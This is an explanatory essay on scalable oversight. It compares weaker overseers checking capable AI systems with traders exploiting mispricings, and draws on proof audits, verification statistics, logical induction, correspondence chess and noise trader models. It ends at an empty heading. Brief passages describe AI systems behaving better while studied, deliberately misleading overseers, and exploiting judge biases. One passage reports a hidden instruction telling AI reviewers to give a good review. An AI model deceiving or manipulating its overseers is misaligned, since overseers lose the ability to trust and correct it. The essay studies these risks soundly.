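# Can weaker overseers reliably find exploitable errors in more capable systems?

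## The question, and why markets are a useful comparison

AI systems now write proofs, software and scientific analysis that many of the people responsible for checking the work could not have produced. Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise such systems with people or weaker models as the judges. Much of it depends on whether a judge who is worse at a task can reliably find mistakes in the work of a system that is better at it. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A market price usually reflects more information than any one trader has, yet some prices stay wrong for years in ways that traders can describe.

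A dispute from August 2026 shows what this kind of judging is like. On August 1 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an unreleased model. One concerns games in which a referee questions two players who share an entangled quantum state but cannot talk to each other. According to the theorem, if even the best strategy sometimes loses a single round, the chance of winning *n* rounds at once falls exponentially as *n* grows. Two days later Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, reported a mistake in an early step, which picks out rounds one at a time. As they read it, the rule was to continue whenever the average chance of winning a remaining round exceeded a small number δ, and then to pick a round that the players lose with probability above δ. Their counterexample has two rounds, δ = 0.1, and a 95% chance of winning each round. Since 0.95 exceeds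 0.1, the procedure has to continue, but the players lose each round only 5% of the time, so there is no round to pick. Checking this requires understanding percentages but no quantum theory.

Later that month, Sienicki and Sienicki explained that the objection was wrong because it addressed a corrupted formula, although its mathematics was sound. Apparently the symbol that turns "win" into "lose" had dropped out somewhere between the manuscript and the reviewers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that OpenAI had also released certificates for all ten results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. In October, OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's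 *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The two episodes look much alike from the outside, but only the October one involved a mistake by the machine.

### Overseers, capability gaps and ground truth

An overseer is the person, model or team that judges another system's outputs and can reject or correct them. The capability gap is how much better the overseen system is than the overseer at a given task. The gap depends on the task, so a reviewer who is far behind the system on quantum information theory can still be able to test one inequality. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures the gap with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a 400-point lead makes the stronger player roughly a ten-to-one favorite.

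Real oversight usually lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of both the system and the overseer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this condition in its mathematical model of a person reviewing an AI's claim. In the model, every statement is either true or false, but neither the person nor the AI can look up which.

The term "scalable oversight" has had two meanings. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising a system when human evaluation time is limited. Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is a detailed human evaluation that takes too long to run after every cleaning. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quicker substitutes, such as asking someone whether the room is clean or checking for visible dirt. The human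 can recognize a clean room but doesn't have time to check after every cleaning. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used the term for supervising systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More time would solve the cleaning problem, but it might not help a reviewer who cannot follow a proof. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions and finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

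To test an oversight method, somebody has to know whether it worked. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the answers only at the end. In the first trial, an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about a long story they had no time to read in full. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

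The trial was small, with five people per task and 100 questions. The researchers also dropped one person from each group who did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions), because someone who already knows the material isn't a weaker overseer. This exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves four people per task.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Finding one mistake, predicting a class of mistakes and certifying that no serious mistake remains are different tasks, and an overseer can be good at one but useless at another.

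An overseer needs to succeed only once to find a mistake, and it can do so even when it is less capable than the system it checks. Liu describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a checking program from Liu's own group, then found an error while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model. OSVerify organizes the checking better, with one AI agent proposing possible errors and another deciding whether each is real. This is one case, though, and Liu chose to report it.

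To predict a class of mistakes, the overseer has to say beforehand where the system will go wrong, or in which direction. If someone showed that a model's proofs tend to confuse an event with its opposite, reviewers would know which lines to read twice. A single confirmed slip doesn't establish such a tendency, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that one counterexample cannot support general claims about AI-written proofs.

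Certifying is by far the hardest, because it means claiming that no errors are present. An overseer whose objections are almost always right can still approve many wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures this for three kinds of automatic check. When a language model graded its own answers to olympiad problems, the answers it rejected were almost always wrong, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Checks that a logic-puzzle solution satisfied its constraints caught 35–56% of failures, and public test cases for computer code caught 82–91%. Rejections by these last two checks are always correct, because they test conditions that any right answer must meet, but wrong answers can still pass.

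Zhang and colleagues give a more everyday example. A conference organizer wants to confirm an AI's claim that a schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule has *J* requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a bad schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI argues. This guarantee is real, but finding a conflict can take many checks. With 100 requirements and a single hidden conflict, the organizer must check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

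An exploitable error is a mistake whose place or direction the overseer can predict well enough to gain by acting on it, after costs. Suppose the overseer thinks an output is wrong with probability *p*. Correcting a real error gains *G*, rejecting sound work loses *L*, and looking and acting cost *c*. Then acting pays when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*.

If *G* and *L* are both worth ten hours of work and *c* is two hours, *p* has to exceed 0.6. If the overseer knows only that a model gets one answer in fifty wrong, *p* is 0.02 for every answer. That doesn't justify rejecting any of them, unless a missed error does about fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. The overseer knows the system makes mistakes, but none of them is exploitable.

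### What "reliably" means

An overseer can catch every error by rejecting everything, so its detection rate (the share of bad outputs it rejects) means little without its false-alarm rate (the share of good outputs it rejects). "Reliably" is best read as a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

Liu reports figures in this form for proofs, with false alarms held to at most 5%. The checkers ran on deliberately weak models to imitate an overseer facing problems beyond what it can reliably handle. On a set of research-level proofs, simply asking gpt-oss-120b for a verdict caught none of the invalid ones, because the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof. Sixteen votes from the same model caught 35.9% of the invalid proofs. OSVerify caught 58.0%, and 62.3% after its developers trained the part that confirms errors. These figures are rough because the set had only 35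 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allowed just one false alarm.

The detection rate depends heavily on the limit. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that, on competition problems, the untrained OSVerify detected 70.4% of invalid proofs at a 5% limit and none at a limit of zero. With training, it detected 85.8% at a limit of zero. Saying only that this checker "works" would not distinguish between these results.

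How much of the accepted work is wrong also depends on how many errors there are to begin with. Suppose 100 proofs come in and half are wrong. A checker that catches 58% of the wrong proofs and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones will accept 21 wrong proofs and about 47 correct ones, so nearly a third of what it accepts is wrong. If only ten of the 100 are wrong, about 5% of what the same checker accepts is wrong.

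### Prices and the people who bet against them

An asset's price is what a buyer pays for it today, and its fundamental value is what it is worth given the payments it will make. Suppose a share will pay $5 a year indefinitely, and investors want a 10% annual return for holding something that risky. They should value it at $50, since 10% of $50 is $5. If it trades at $40, a trader who has done this calculation can buy it and wait for the price to rise.

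Arbitrage is buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced, which pushes prices toward their proper value. In the textbook version, the trader buys and sells the same thing at the same time at different prices and takes no risk. In practice, most arbitrage is a bet that a price gap will close. The gap may widen first, a danger economists call noise trader risk.

The efficient market hypothesis holds that competition of this sort has already brought the available information into prices, so nobody can predictably earn more than a fair reward for the risk they take. Prices can still be wrong. The $50 share will turn out to have been badly overpriced if the company fails next year, but according to the hypothesis, nobody could have predicted the direction of that error from public information. Relative efficiency applies the same idea to any system and any particular observer.

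An anomaly is a published pattern that predicts stock returns but that standard theory does not explain. Researchers have documented more than 150. A well-known one is that shares in small companies have tended to outperform shares in large ones. Economists disagree about what the patterns mean. Some may be mispricing, some may be payment for a risk that the theory leaves out, and others may be flukes that survived because researchers tried many patterns and published the best. The disagreement is hard to settle because finance lacks a reliable ground truth for prices, so any test of whether prices are right also tests a theory of what the right price is.

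Even so, markets have a long record, which AI research mostly lacks, of weaker parties staking their own money on predicting the errors of a better-informed system. The record covers what the attempts cost and how the error patterns they found changed after publication, when many of them shrank. The two settings correspond roughly as follows.

| In a market | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Price | Model output |
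| Fundamental value | Ground truth |
| Arbitrageur | Overseer |
| Anomaly | A class of mistakes the overseer can predict |
| Profit after costs | A justified correction |
| Settlement, as when a bond pays out | The truth becoming known |

### Where the comparison fails

An AI system might behave better while it is being studied, but a price won't, because it is a by-product of trades and has no aims. Bowman and colleagues want oversight methods that still work when models are "acting intentionally to mislead us," which theories of mispricing don't have to allow for. A system doesn't need to be very clever to influence its judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with an instruction to AI reviewers to give a good review, placed inside a figure in tiny type the same color as the graph. In that case a human was trying to influence an AI reviewer, but the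 trick doesn't depend on those roles. Zhang and colleagues point out that language-model judges favor answers for their position, length or authorship, and that a system under review could exploit these biases. A pattern in a model's past errors is therefore weaker evidence than a pattern in past prices, because the model may not yet have had a reason to conceal anything.

A trader can also decline to trade. An investor who understands only three shares out of thousands can bet on those and ignore the rest, and nobody will count the omissions as failures. An overseer, however, often has to rule on whatever it is given. In the review procedure of Zhang and colleagues, a claim that has not passed enough checks when the budget runs out is rejected by default. This protects against false claims but also rejects true ones that needed more time. Because traders choose what to bet on, their successes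 are evidence that weaker parties can find mistakes and can sometimes predict a class of them, but hardly evidence about certification, which traders don't have to attempt.

The last difference is what happens after someone spots an error. Buying an underpriced share raises its price, so the trade that profits from the mistake also helps to correct it, and the trader doesn't have to persuade anyone. When someone spots an error in a model's output, somebody still has to accept the objection and make a repair, and the repair can be wrong too. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, another AI system reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error, which broke the proof again.

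## When a system makes no mistake its observer can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, calls a system "efficient" when a particular observer cannot foresee its mistakes. He defines the term in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Whether a system is efficient depends on the observer and the domain. A chess program can be efficient relative to a beginner but not relative to a stronger program, and a system that is efficient at chess may be hopeless at medicine.

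A system can be efficient relative to an observer in two ways. It is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would do better by the system's own preferences.

Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would get the exact number wrong. But it would be odd for a person to expect its answer to be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and adjust its answer. The closest familiar case is the price of a heavily traded share. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves over a month in the shares of S&P 500 companies is mistaken.

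Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and a person could notice habits in its play, such as moving the queen more often than winning required. An unaided person can't find any such habit in the newer engine. If the newer engine makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur should conclude that they have missed something.

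"Predict" here refers to the average error. Suppose a $50 share has a 90% chance of rising by $1 next week and a 10% chance of falling by $9. An observer can say that it will probably rise, but the average change is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9 = 0, so buying it earns nothing on average. If *x* is the true value, *x̂* the system's estimate and *I* everything the observer knows, epistemic efficiency means that

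E[*x* − *x̂* | *I*] = 0.

A system is efficient if its overseer can't improve on its answers. An efficient system that has to give a single answer can still be wrong most of the time. If it must say which of ten boxes holds a prize, and there are no clues, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. The overseer knows this but can't name a better box. That knowledge is still useful if the overseer is free to ignore the answer, which may be too unreliable to act on.

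### Predictable errors that nobody can profit from

Yudkowsky distinguishes efficiency from inexploitability. A market is inexploitable when nobody can make money from its errors, even errors that many people can see.

His example is a hypothetical town with overpriced houses. It has 100,000 houses, of which 10,000 are for sale. Twenty thousand buyers are convinced that prices can only go up, while 10,000 professional investors expect the local oil business to collapse and prices to fall. In the stock market, investors who expect a fall can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later at a lower price. Their selling brings the price down. Houses can't be sold short, because nobody can borrow a particular house, sell it and later return an identical one. The investors can only decline to buy, so the 20,000 enthusiasts bid against one another until half of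 them give up. The price is too high and will predictably fall, but the investors who predicted this earn nothing.

A predictably underpriced house wouldn't stay underpriced for long, because any of the investors could buy it. The errors that remain in this market are therefore mostly overpricing, so a buyer has more reason to worry about paying too much than to hope for a bargain.

Companies make errors of this kind too. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many traders had considered a mistake for years. The traders had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it persisted. The company's decisions were inefficient, but its share price could have been efficient the whole time because it already reflected the poor management. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. Outsiders can often name something a company should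 do differently, and they are often right.

Adequacy, the other property, is about whether a society has already collected the easy gains by some measure that matters, such as lives saved per dollar. Yudkowsky's example is winter depression. The standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, doesn't work for everyone. He looked for trials of much more light, found none, and hung about 130 bulbs in his own home, which seems to have mostly cured one case. That is weak evidence about the treatment. His explanation for the missing trials is more relevant here. Researchers compete hard for citations and funders for prestige, so a useful study that brings neither may never happen.

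All three properties have counterparts in oversight. Suppose a reviewer knows that a model's cost estimates run 10% low but can only approve or reject whole plans. The model is not efficient relative to this reviewer, but the reviewer can't exploit the error without permission to adjust the figure. If the organization would benefit from giving that permission but nobody in it has a reason to, its oversight is inadequate.

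### The argument that no predictable error remains

The argument for expecting efficiency from a very capable system has three premises: the system can do any reasoning that the overseer can, it applies that reasoning to the case at hand, and it aims to be right, so it corrects any bias the reasoning reveals. If all three are true, the system makes no error that the overseer could have predicted. Whether to expect efficiency therefore depends on how often each premise is true.

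Yudkowsky says the overseer's reasoning is available to the system only if the system can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use. If people can consider some true possibility that the system cannot represent, they will sometimes predict better than it does. The premise that the reasoning is available can also fail in a more ordinary way, when the overseer has information the system lacks. A nurse who has just seen a patient may know something that is missing from the records given to a diagnostic model. Company insiders can sometimes predict a share price for the same reason. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this advantage unless the system can find a way to get the missing information.

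The overseer's tools also matter, because a person with a computer is a different observer from the same person without one. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) running his old games through modern engines, which found serious errors in almost all of them.

The premise that the system applies the reasoning is easier to defend for markets than for AI models. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Nintendo shares cost a dollar because nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario, the first fund to find out would buy them until the price rose too high for the discovery to yield any more profit. Each trader needs to contribute only one piece of knowledge and can profit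 by doing so. A single AI model writing an answer has no crowd of traders competing to correct it. Its training removes some errors and extra thinking time may remove others, but it can still fail to use knowledge it has.

A reader of Yudkowsky's Arbital entry offered a shorter proof in the comments. It assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. It concludes that if a human could predict one of those errors, the AI could too and would already have removed it. This doesn't follow if "better" only means predicting more errors. A system might foresee 95 of every 100 errors it would otherwise make while a person foresees only ten, but the person's ten could include some of the five that the system misses. Efficiency requires the system to foresee every error the person foresees. If "better"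 means that, the proof assumes its conclusion.

The premise that the system aims to be right fails in a different way. Instrumental efficiency concerns how well a system satisfies its own preferences, so an instrumentally efficient system could still tell its overseer falsehoods. Most customers know less about cars than a used-car dealer does, but they can correctly predict that the dealer's first price will be too high because they know the dealer's motives. Similarly, an overseer who knows that training rewarded a model for sounding confident can predict that it will understate its doubts. This works only if the overseer has identified the motive correctly, and a capable system may anticipate the overseer's correction and adjust for it, as a dealer who expects haggling starts with a higher price.

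The argument is therefore most convincing where the relevant information is public and success is easy to score, as with a chess position or a heavily traded share. For a long report or a piece of research, it gives overseers a reason to check their objections carefully, but it doesn't show that those objections will always be wrong.

### Better in some ways and worse in others

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. He wrote that being efficient relative to someone is roughly being smarter than them in every way, whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. He saw no sudden change in the safety problem, or in the economic value of AI, at the point where a system becomes better at everything. He thought that point was a fundamental threshold only for "how hard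 it is for humans to do anything useful."

Yudkowsky answered that one should expect efficiency from a system with enough raw cognitive power, and that market prices and superhuman game programs are understandable precedents. He also considered the concept a compact reply to people who predict that a very intelligent AI will follow some plan when they can already see a better one. But he agreed that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

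Christiano's point seems right for safety research in general. A system can be dangerous long before it is better than people at everything, and he noted that assuming it is better at everything makes the safety problem easier. But the threshold he set aside is central to scalable oversight, which depends on whether humans can still do something useful. His description of real systems is encouraging for overseers, because a system that is worse than they are in some respects leaves errors they can catch.

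A program can win nearly every game and still make errors that a weaker player could spot. So Yudkowsky went too far in saying that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain couldn't even play superhuman chess and therefore doesn't matter. In the entry itself, he describes chess programs that play far better than any human but whose odd moves are sometimes real mistakes. Weaker players have since beaten superhuman Go programs.

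### How large the gap has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person who is moderately better than you at chess will usually win, but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. A move that looks bad should make you doubt your own analysis only when the gap in skill is much larger. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has such a lead over most players, but not over Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

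A small calculation shows how this works. Let *b* be the share of the system's moves that are blunders, *r* the chance that the overseer recognizes a blunder, and *f* the chance that a sound move looks like a blunder to the overseer. When a move looks bad, the probability that it really is bad is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In a hypothetical game, an opponent blunders on 5% of moves, and an overseer recognizes half of those blunders but also wrongly suspects 5% of the sound moves. A suspected move is then a real blunder about a third of the time, so the overseer should object if the benefit of catching an error is more than twice the harm of a false alarm. If the opponent instead blunders on one move in a thousand, and the overseer recognizes only a tenth of those blunders but still suspects 5% of the sound moves, a suspected move is a real blunder only about once in 500 cases. Efficiency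 can therefore set in gradually. As the capability gap grows, the system makes fewer errors and the overseer recognizes a smaller share of them, while the false alarms continue.

The result also depends on *f*, which the overseer can sometimes reduce without getting better at the task. Studying a suspicious move for an hour, or asking a second person, may remove most false alarms. In the second case, cutting *f* from 5% to 0.1% would raise the chance that a suspicion is correct from one in 500 to about one in 11.

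### A version with a proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines inexploitability exactly and proves that a system can have it. The paper describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability serves as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives a statement a 70% probability has to buy and sell shares in it at 70 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes more theorems every day.

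A trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell from the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, when its holdings are valued under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems published so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this particular limit on computation isn't crucial to the definition. The permitted traders serve as the observer, so changing which traders are permitted changes the standard the market must meet.

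Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share is then worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day for as long as the market repeats the mistake, which puts the trader $500 ahead after 1,000 days.

Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, but nobody can prove either. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 together. If the market keeps offering those prices, a trader can exploit it by buying both repeatedly.

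There are other errors that traders can't exploit. If the distant digits of π are hard to compute, a logical inductor learns to give about a 10% probability to the claim that a particular one is a 7. Each digit either is a 7 or isn't, so 10% is never the true answer, but a trader with no fast way to compute the digits can't make money from the error.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction. Their algorithm goes through a list containing every efficiently computable trader and limits how much each can lose. It combines them into one fund, with much smaller stakes for traders further down the list. On each day *n*, it searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, however the statements turn out. The fund's total gain therefore stays below $1, the sum of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …. If any single trader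 could make unlimited profits, the fund would make them too, so no trader can.

Such prices exist only because traders must respond to prices smoothly. A trader allowed to switch abruptly could profit at any price from the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. A trader who moves smoothly from buying to selling must reach a price at which it does neither.

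The algorithm satisfies each premise of the informal argument by design. It lists every strategy the observers could use, takes those strategies into account before setting prices, and is built only to deny the observers a profit. A language model isn't built this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Why the theorem promises nothing about a given day

Even for a true logical inductor, the guarantee rules out only unlimited profits over unlimited time. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still meet the criterion, since a trader can make only a finite amount of money in that time. So an engineer can't rely on the theorem to decide whether to trust one of the inductor's probabilities today.

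The algorithm's protection can be weak early on. The trader in position *k* on the list joins the fund only on day *k*, so the algorithm ignores it before then. After that, a version of this trader that can lose at most *b* dollars has a weight of 2<sup>−(*k*+*b*)</sup> in the fund. The fund gains less than $1, and the other traders' losses can offset at most $2 of this trader's contribution, so the trader's own profit is below 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars. For the twentieth trader with a $10 loss limit, this ceiling is about $3.2 billion. The proof doesn't show that any trader earns this much, but it doesn't rule out large profits before they stop.

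A better algorithm might shorten the wait, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor has a computable bound on how long it takes to learn. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement, a day by which the statement's price would be above 99 cents, or as close to a dollar as one liked. Then a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price had missed one of these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, and the price of an unprovable one eventually stays some distance below a dollar, so it would miss a deadline. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in general.

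Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the poor convergence and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical." They do prove that a computable system can keep a whole class of observers, including some who know things it hasn't proved yet, from making unlimited profits. But an overseer is often trying to prevent one serious mistake, and a logical inductor can make many serious mistakes without violating the criterion.

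### How far people can still correct chess engines

Yudkowsky thought that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but that an International Grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move. Correspondence chess is a good way to check this today because players have days for each move and may use engines. A player therefore usually wins only by finding something that both the opponent and the opponent's engine missed.

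Not long ago, people could predict some of the mistakes chess engines made. Edwards describes a game that followed an opening from a 2014 book, which recommended castling on move 21. Castling led to an endgame with an extra pawn for White, so the engines of the time rated it highly, but the endgame was a draw because Black could block White's progress on the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won. A strong player could describe the engines' error in general terms. They overvalued an extra pawn in positions that the other side could block, so someone who understood such positions knew where to look for the error.

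In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards won with a move he had prepared before play began. In a shallow search, the move seemed to lose a piece, and its strength appeared only several moves later. Edwards, who had chosen what to examine and checked it with the engine, calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed."

Neural-network engines have almost ended wins in correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. The only ten wins resulted from one player's sudden death, and ten people shared the title. According to Tani's 2026 report, 54% of the games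 in the following final had finished by August 2026, all of them draws. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel puts the share of draws in many tournaments at around 98%.

These tournament results show that specialists with strong computers and months to think now hardly ever find an error large enough to win a game. An unaided amateur who thinks an engine has blundered should therefore assume that the engine is right. The results don't prove that the engines play perfectly, because a player can be slightly worse for most of a chess game and still draw. They also don't show how much the humans contribute, since both players have engines. A match between an engine alone and the same engine with an expert would measure that better.

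Edwards thinks people may still have an advantage in slow maneuvering, when the pawns are fixed and a plan takes dozens of moves to have any effect. In the 32nd world final he tried this against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to lure one of Black's pawns deep into White's half of the board, after which a simple regrouping of his own pieces would overwhelm Black's position. Getting the pawn partway there took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and the game was drawn. If he was right about the position, he had found a weakness in engine-assisted play that the 50-move rule kept him from exploiting.

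## Why a known mispricing can persist: noise trader risk and lost funding

The overpriced houses in Yudkowsky's imaginary town stay overpriced because nobody can bet against them. Traders can bet against most shares, so it seems they should correct any error they know about. Milton Friedman in 1953 and Eugene Fama in 1965 argued that they do. Some investors, known as noise traders, act on beliefs that carry no information. Friedman and Fama argued that arbitrage brings the prices these investors distort back toward fundamental value, and that noise traders lose money by buying high and selling low until they have too little left to affect prices.

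*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) shows that a trader who correctly identifies a mispricing and acts on it can still lose money, because the price may move even further from the asset's value before the trader has to sell.

### Two assets with the same dividend

Their model has two assets, each certain to pay the same fixed dividend *r* every period, forever. Anyone can turn a dollar into a unit of the safe asset and back at any time, so its price is always 1. The supply of the other asset is fixed, so its price depends on what investors will pay. Since the dividends are identical, its fundamental value is also 1.

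Every investor lives for two periods, buying assets when young and selling them to the next generation when old, so nobody can wait longer than that for a mispricing to end. A share *m* of investors are noise traders, who overestimate the next price by an amount *b*, which is negative when they are pessimistic. Each period, a new *b* is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean *b*\* and variance *s*². The other investors are sophisticated. They know the current value of *b* but not the next generation's, which will affect the price at which they have to sell.

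All investors dislike risk. Each buys an amount equal to the gain they expect over the safe asset, divided by 2*g* times the variance of the next price, where *g* measures risk aversion. Setting total purchases equal to the supply gives the price:

*p* = 1 + *m*(*b* − *b*\*)/(1 + *r*) + *mb*\*/*r* − 2*gm*²*s*²/(*r*(1 + *r*)²).

The 1 is the fundamental value. The term with *b* − *b*\* is the effect of today's mood: the price rises when noise traders are more optimistic than usual and falls when they are less so. The term *mb*\*/*r* is the effect of their average mood, divided by *r* because a permanent bias affects every future price as well as today's. The last term is a discount for risk. The variance of the price is *m*²*s*²/(1 + *r*)², and investors demand 2*g* times that variance as extra return in every period. The price has to fall by this extra return divided by *r* to provide it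 forever.

Suppose *r* = 0.05, *m* = 0.5, *b*\* = 0, *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 1. The average mood is neutral, so the third term is zero. The discount is 2 × 0.25 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 1.1025), or about 0.09, so the average price is about 0.91. Although the asset has no fundamental risk and the noise traders' errors average zero, the price is below fundamental value about 97% of the time.

Sophisticated investors know this but still don't buy enough to close the gap. At the average price of 91 cents, a buyer expects to gain less than half a cent more than the safe asset would pay. The price at which they will have to sell has a standard deviation of almost five cents, so they will do worse than the safe asset about 46% of the time. De Long and colleagues say noise traders "create their own space," because the risk that keeps others from betting against them comes entirely from the noise traders' changes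 of mood.

Sophisticated investors trade heavily against a large error when it is likely to be brief. If *b* falls to −0.1, the price drops to about 86 cents and they buy 12 times their usual amount, since the mood will probably improve next period. Lasting errors are harder to trade against. A misperception that fades by only a tenth each period moves the price seven times as far as one that vanishes at once. A buyer also can't count on the price recovering by the next period, so the expected gain is smaller relative to the risk.

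The noise traders' errors also have to be shared. If they made unrelated mistakes about thousands of small assets, a sophisticated investor could buy a little of each underpriced one and the risks would mostly cancel.

### Whether mistaken traders disappear

De Long and colleagues show that moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more than sophisticated investors, although Friedman expected noise traders to lose their money and those in the example above do earn less. Optimists hold more of the risky asset, which sells at a discount, so they collect more of its extra return. But their optimism also raises the price they pay, and they tend to buy when other noise traders are buying. They earn more overall only if the risk they create deters enough sophisticated investors from trading against them.

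This takes rather extreme conditions. The formula for the two groups' returns implies that *g* × *m* × *s* must exceed (1 + *r*)². In the example, the product is 0.05 and would have to exceed 1.10, so no amount of optimism would be enough. De Long and colleagues also warn that a high average return may come from a small chance of enormous wealth, while poverty is the likely outcome. Their result makes Friedman's argument incomplete, but it doesn't show that noise traders usually prosper.

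Whether noise traders survive also depends on how newcomers judge success. In one version of the model, a few new investors in each generation switch to whichever approach earned more in the last period, and noise traders never die out if the dividend is also uncertain. In another version, newcomers account for the risk behind those returns, and noise traders dwindle to almost nothing. De Long and colleagues consider the first rule more realistic because people often attribute a high return to skill when it came from taking more risk.

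### Horizon and settlement

The mispricing in the model depends on how long investors can wait. A sophisticated investor who lived forever could buy the underpriced asset for 91 cents, sell the safe one short for a dollar and keep the nine cents. The dividends from one would cover the dividends owed on the other, and the investor would never have to close the position. Even a somewhat longer life helps, because an investor collects more dividends and has more chances to sell at a good price. De Long and colleagues conclude that noise trader risk is an important deterrent only when mistaken beliefs last at least about as long as investors can wait.

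A settlement date would also remove the risk, but the model has none. If everyone knew that the asset would pay a fixed sum next period, buying it for less than its value would be safe, and sophisticated investors would buy as much as they could.

In his 1973 investment guide *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, Burton Malkiel recommended closed-end funds, whose shares trade on an exchange and can cost less than the investments the fund owns. These discounts were then 20–30%, and Malkiel warned that they might widen. De Long and colleagues note that he dropped the recommendation from the fourth edition, when discounts were small, and restored it in the fifth, after they had widened. The small discounts were still visible errors, but they apparently weren't large enough to justify the risk of trading on them.

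The 1990 model has a technical weakness. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, reports Loewenstein and Willard's result that the two assets would have the same price if the model determined interest rates internally, ruled out negative prices or limited borrowing. Any one of these changes would be enough, and all three sound reasonable. Gromb and Vayanos think the broader point survives because unpredictable demand still makes arbitrage risky. They treat the investors' short lives as a stand-in for financial constraints, which other models describe directly.

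### Clients who leave after a loss

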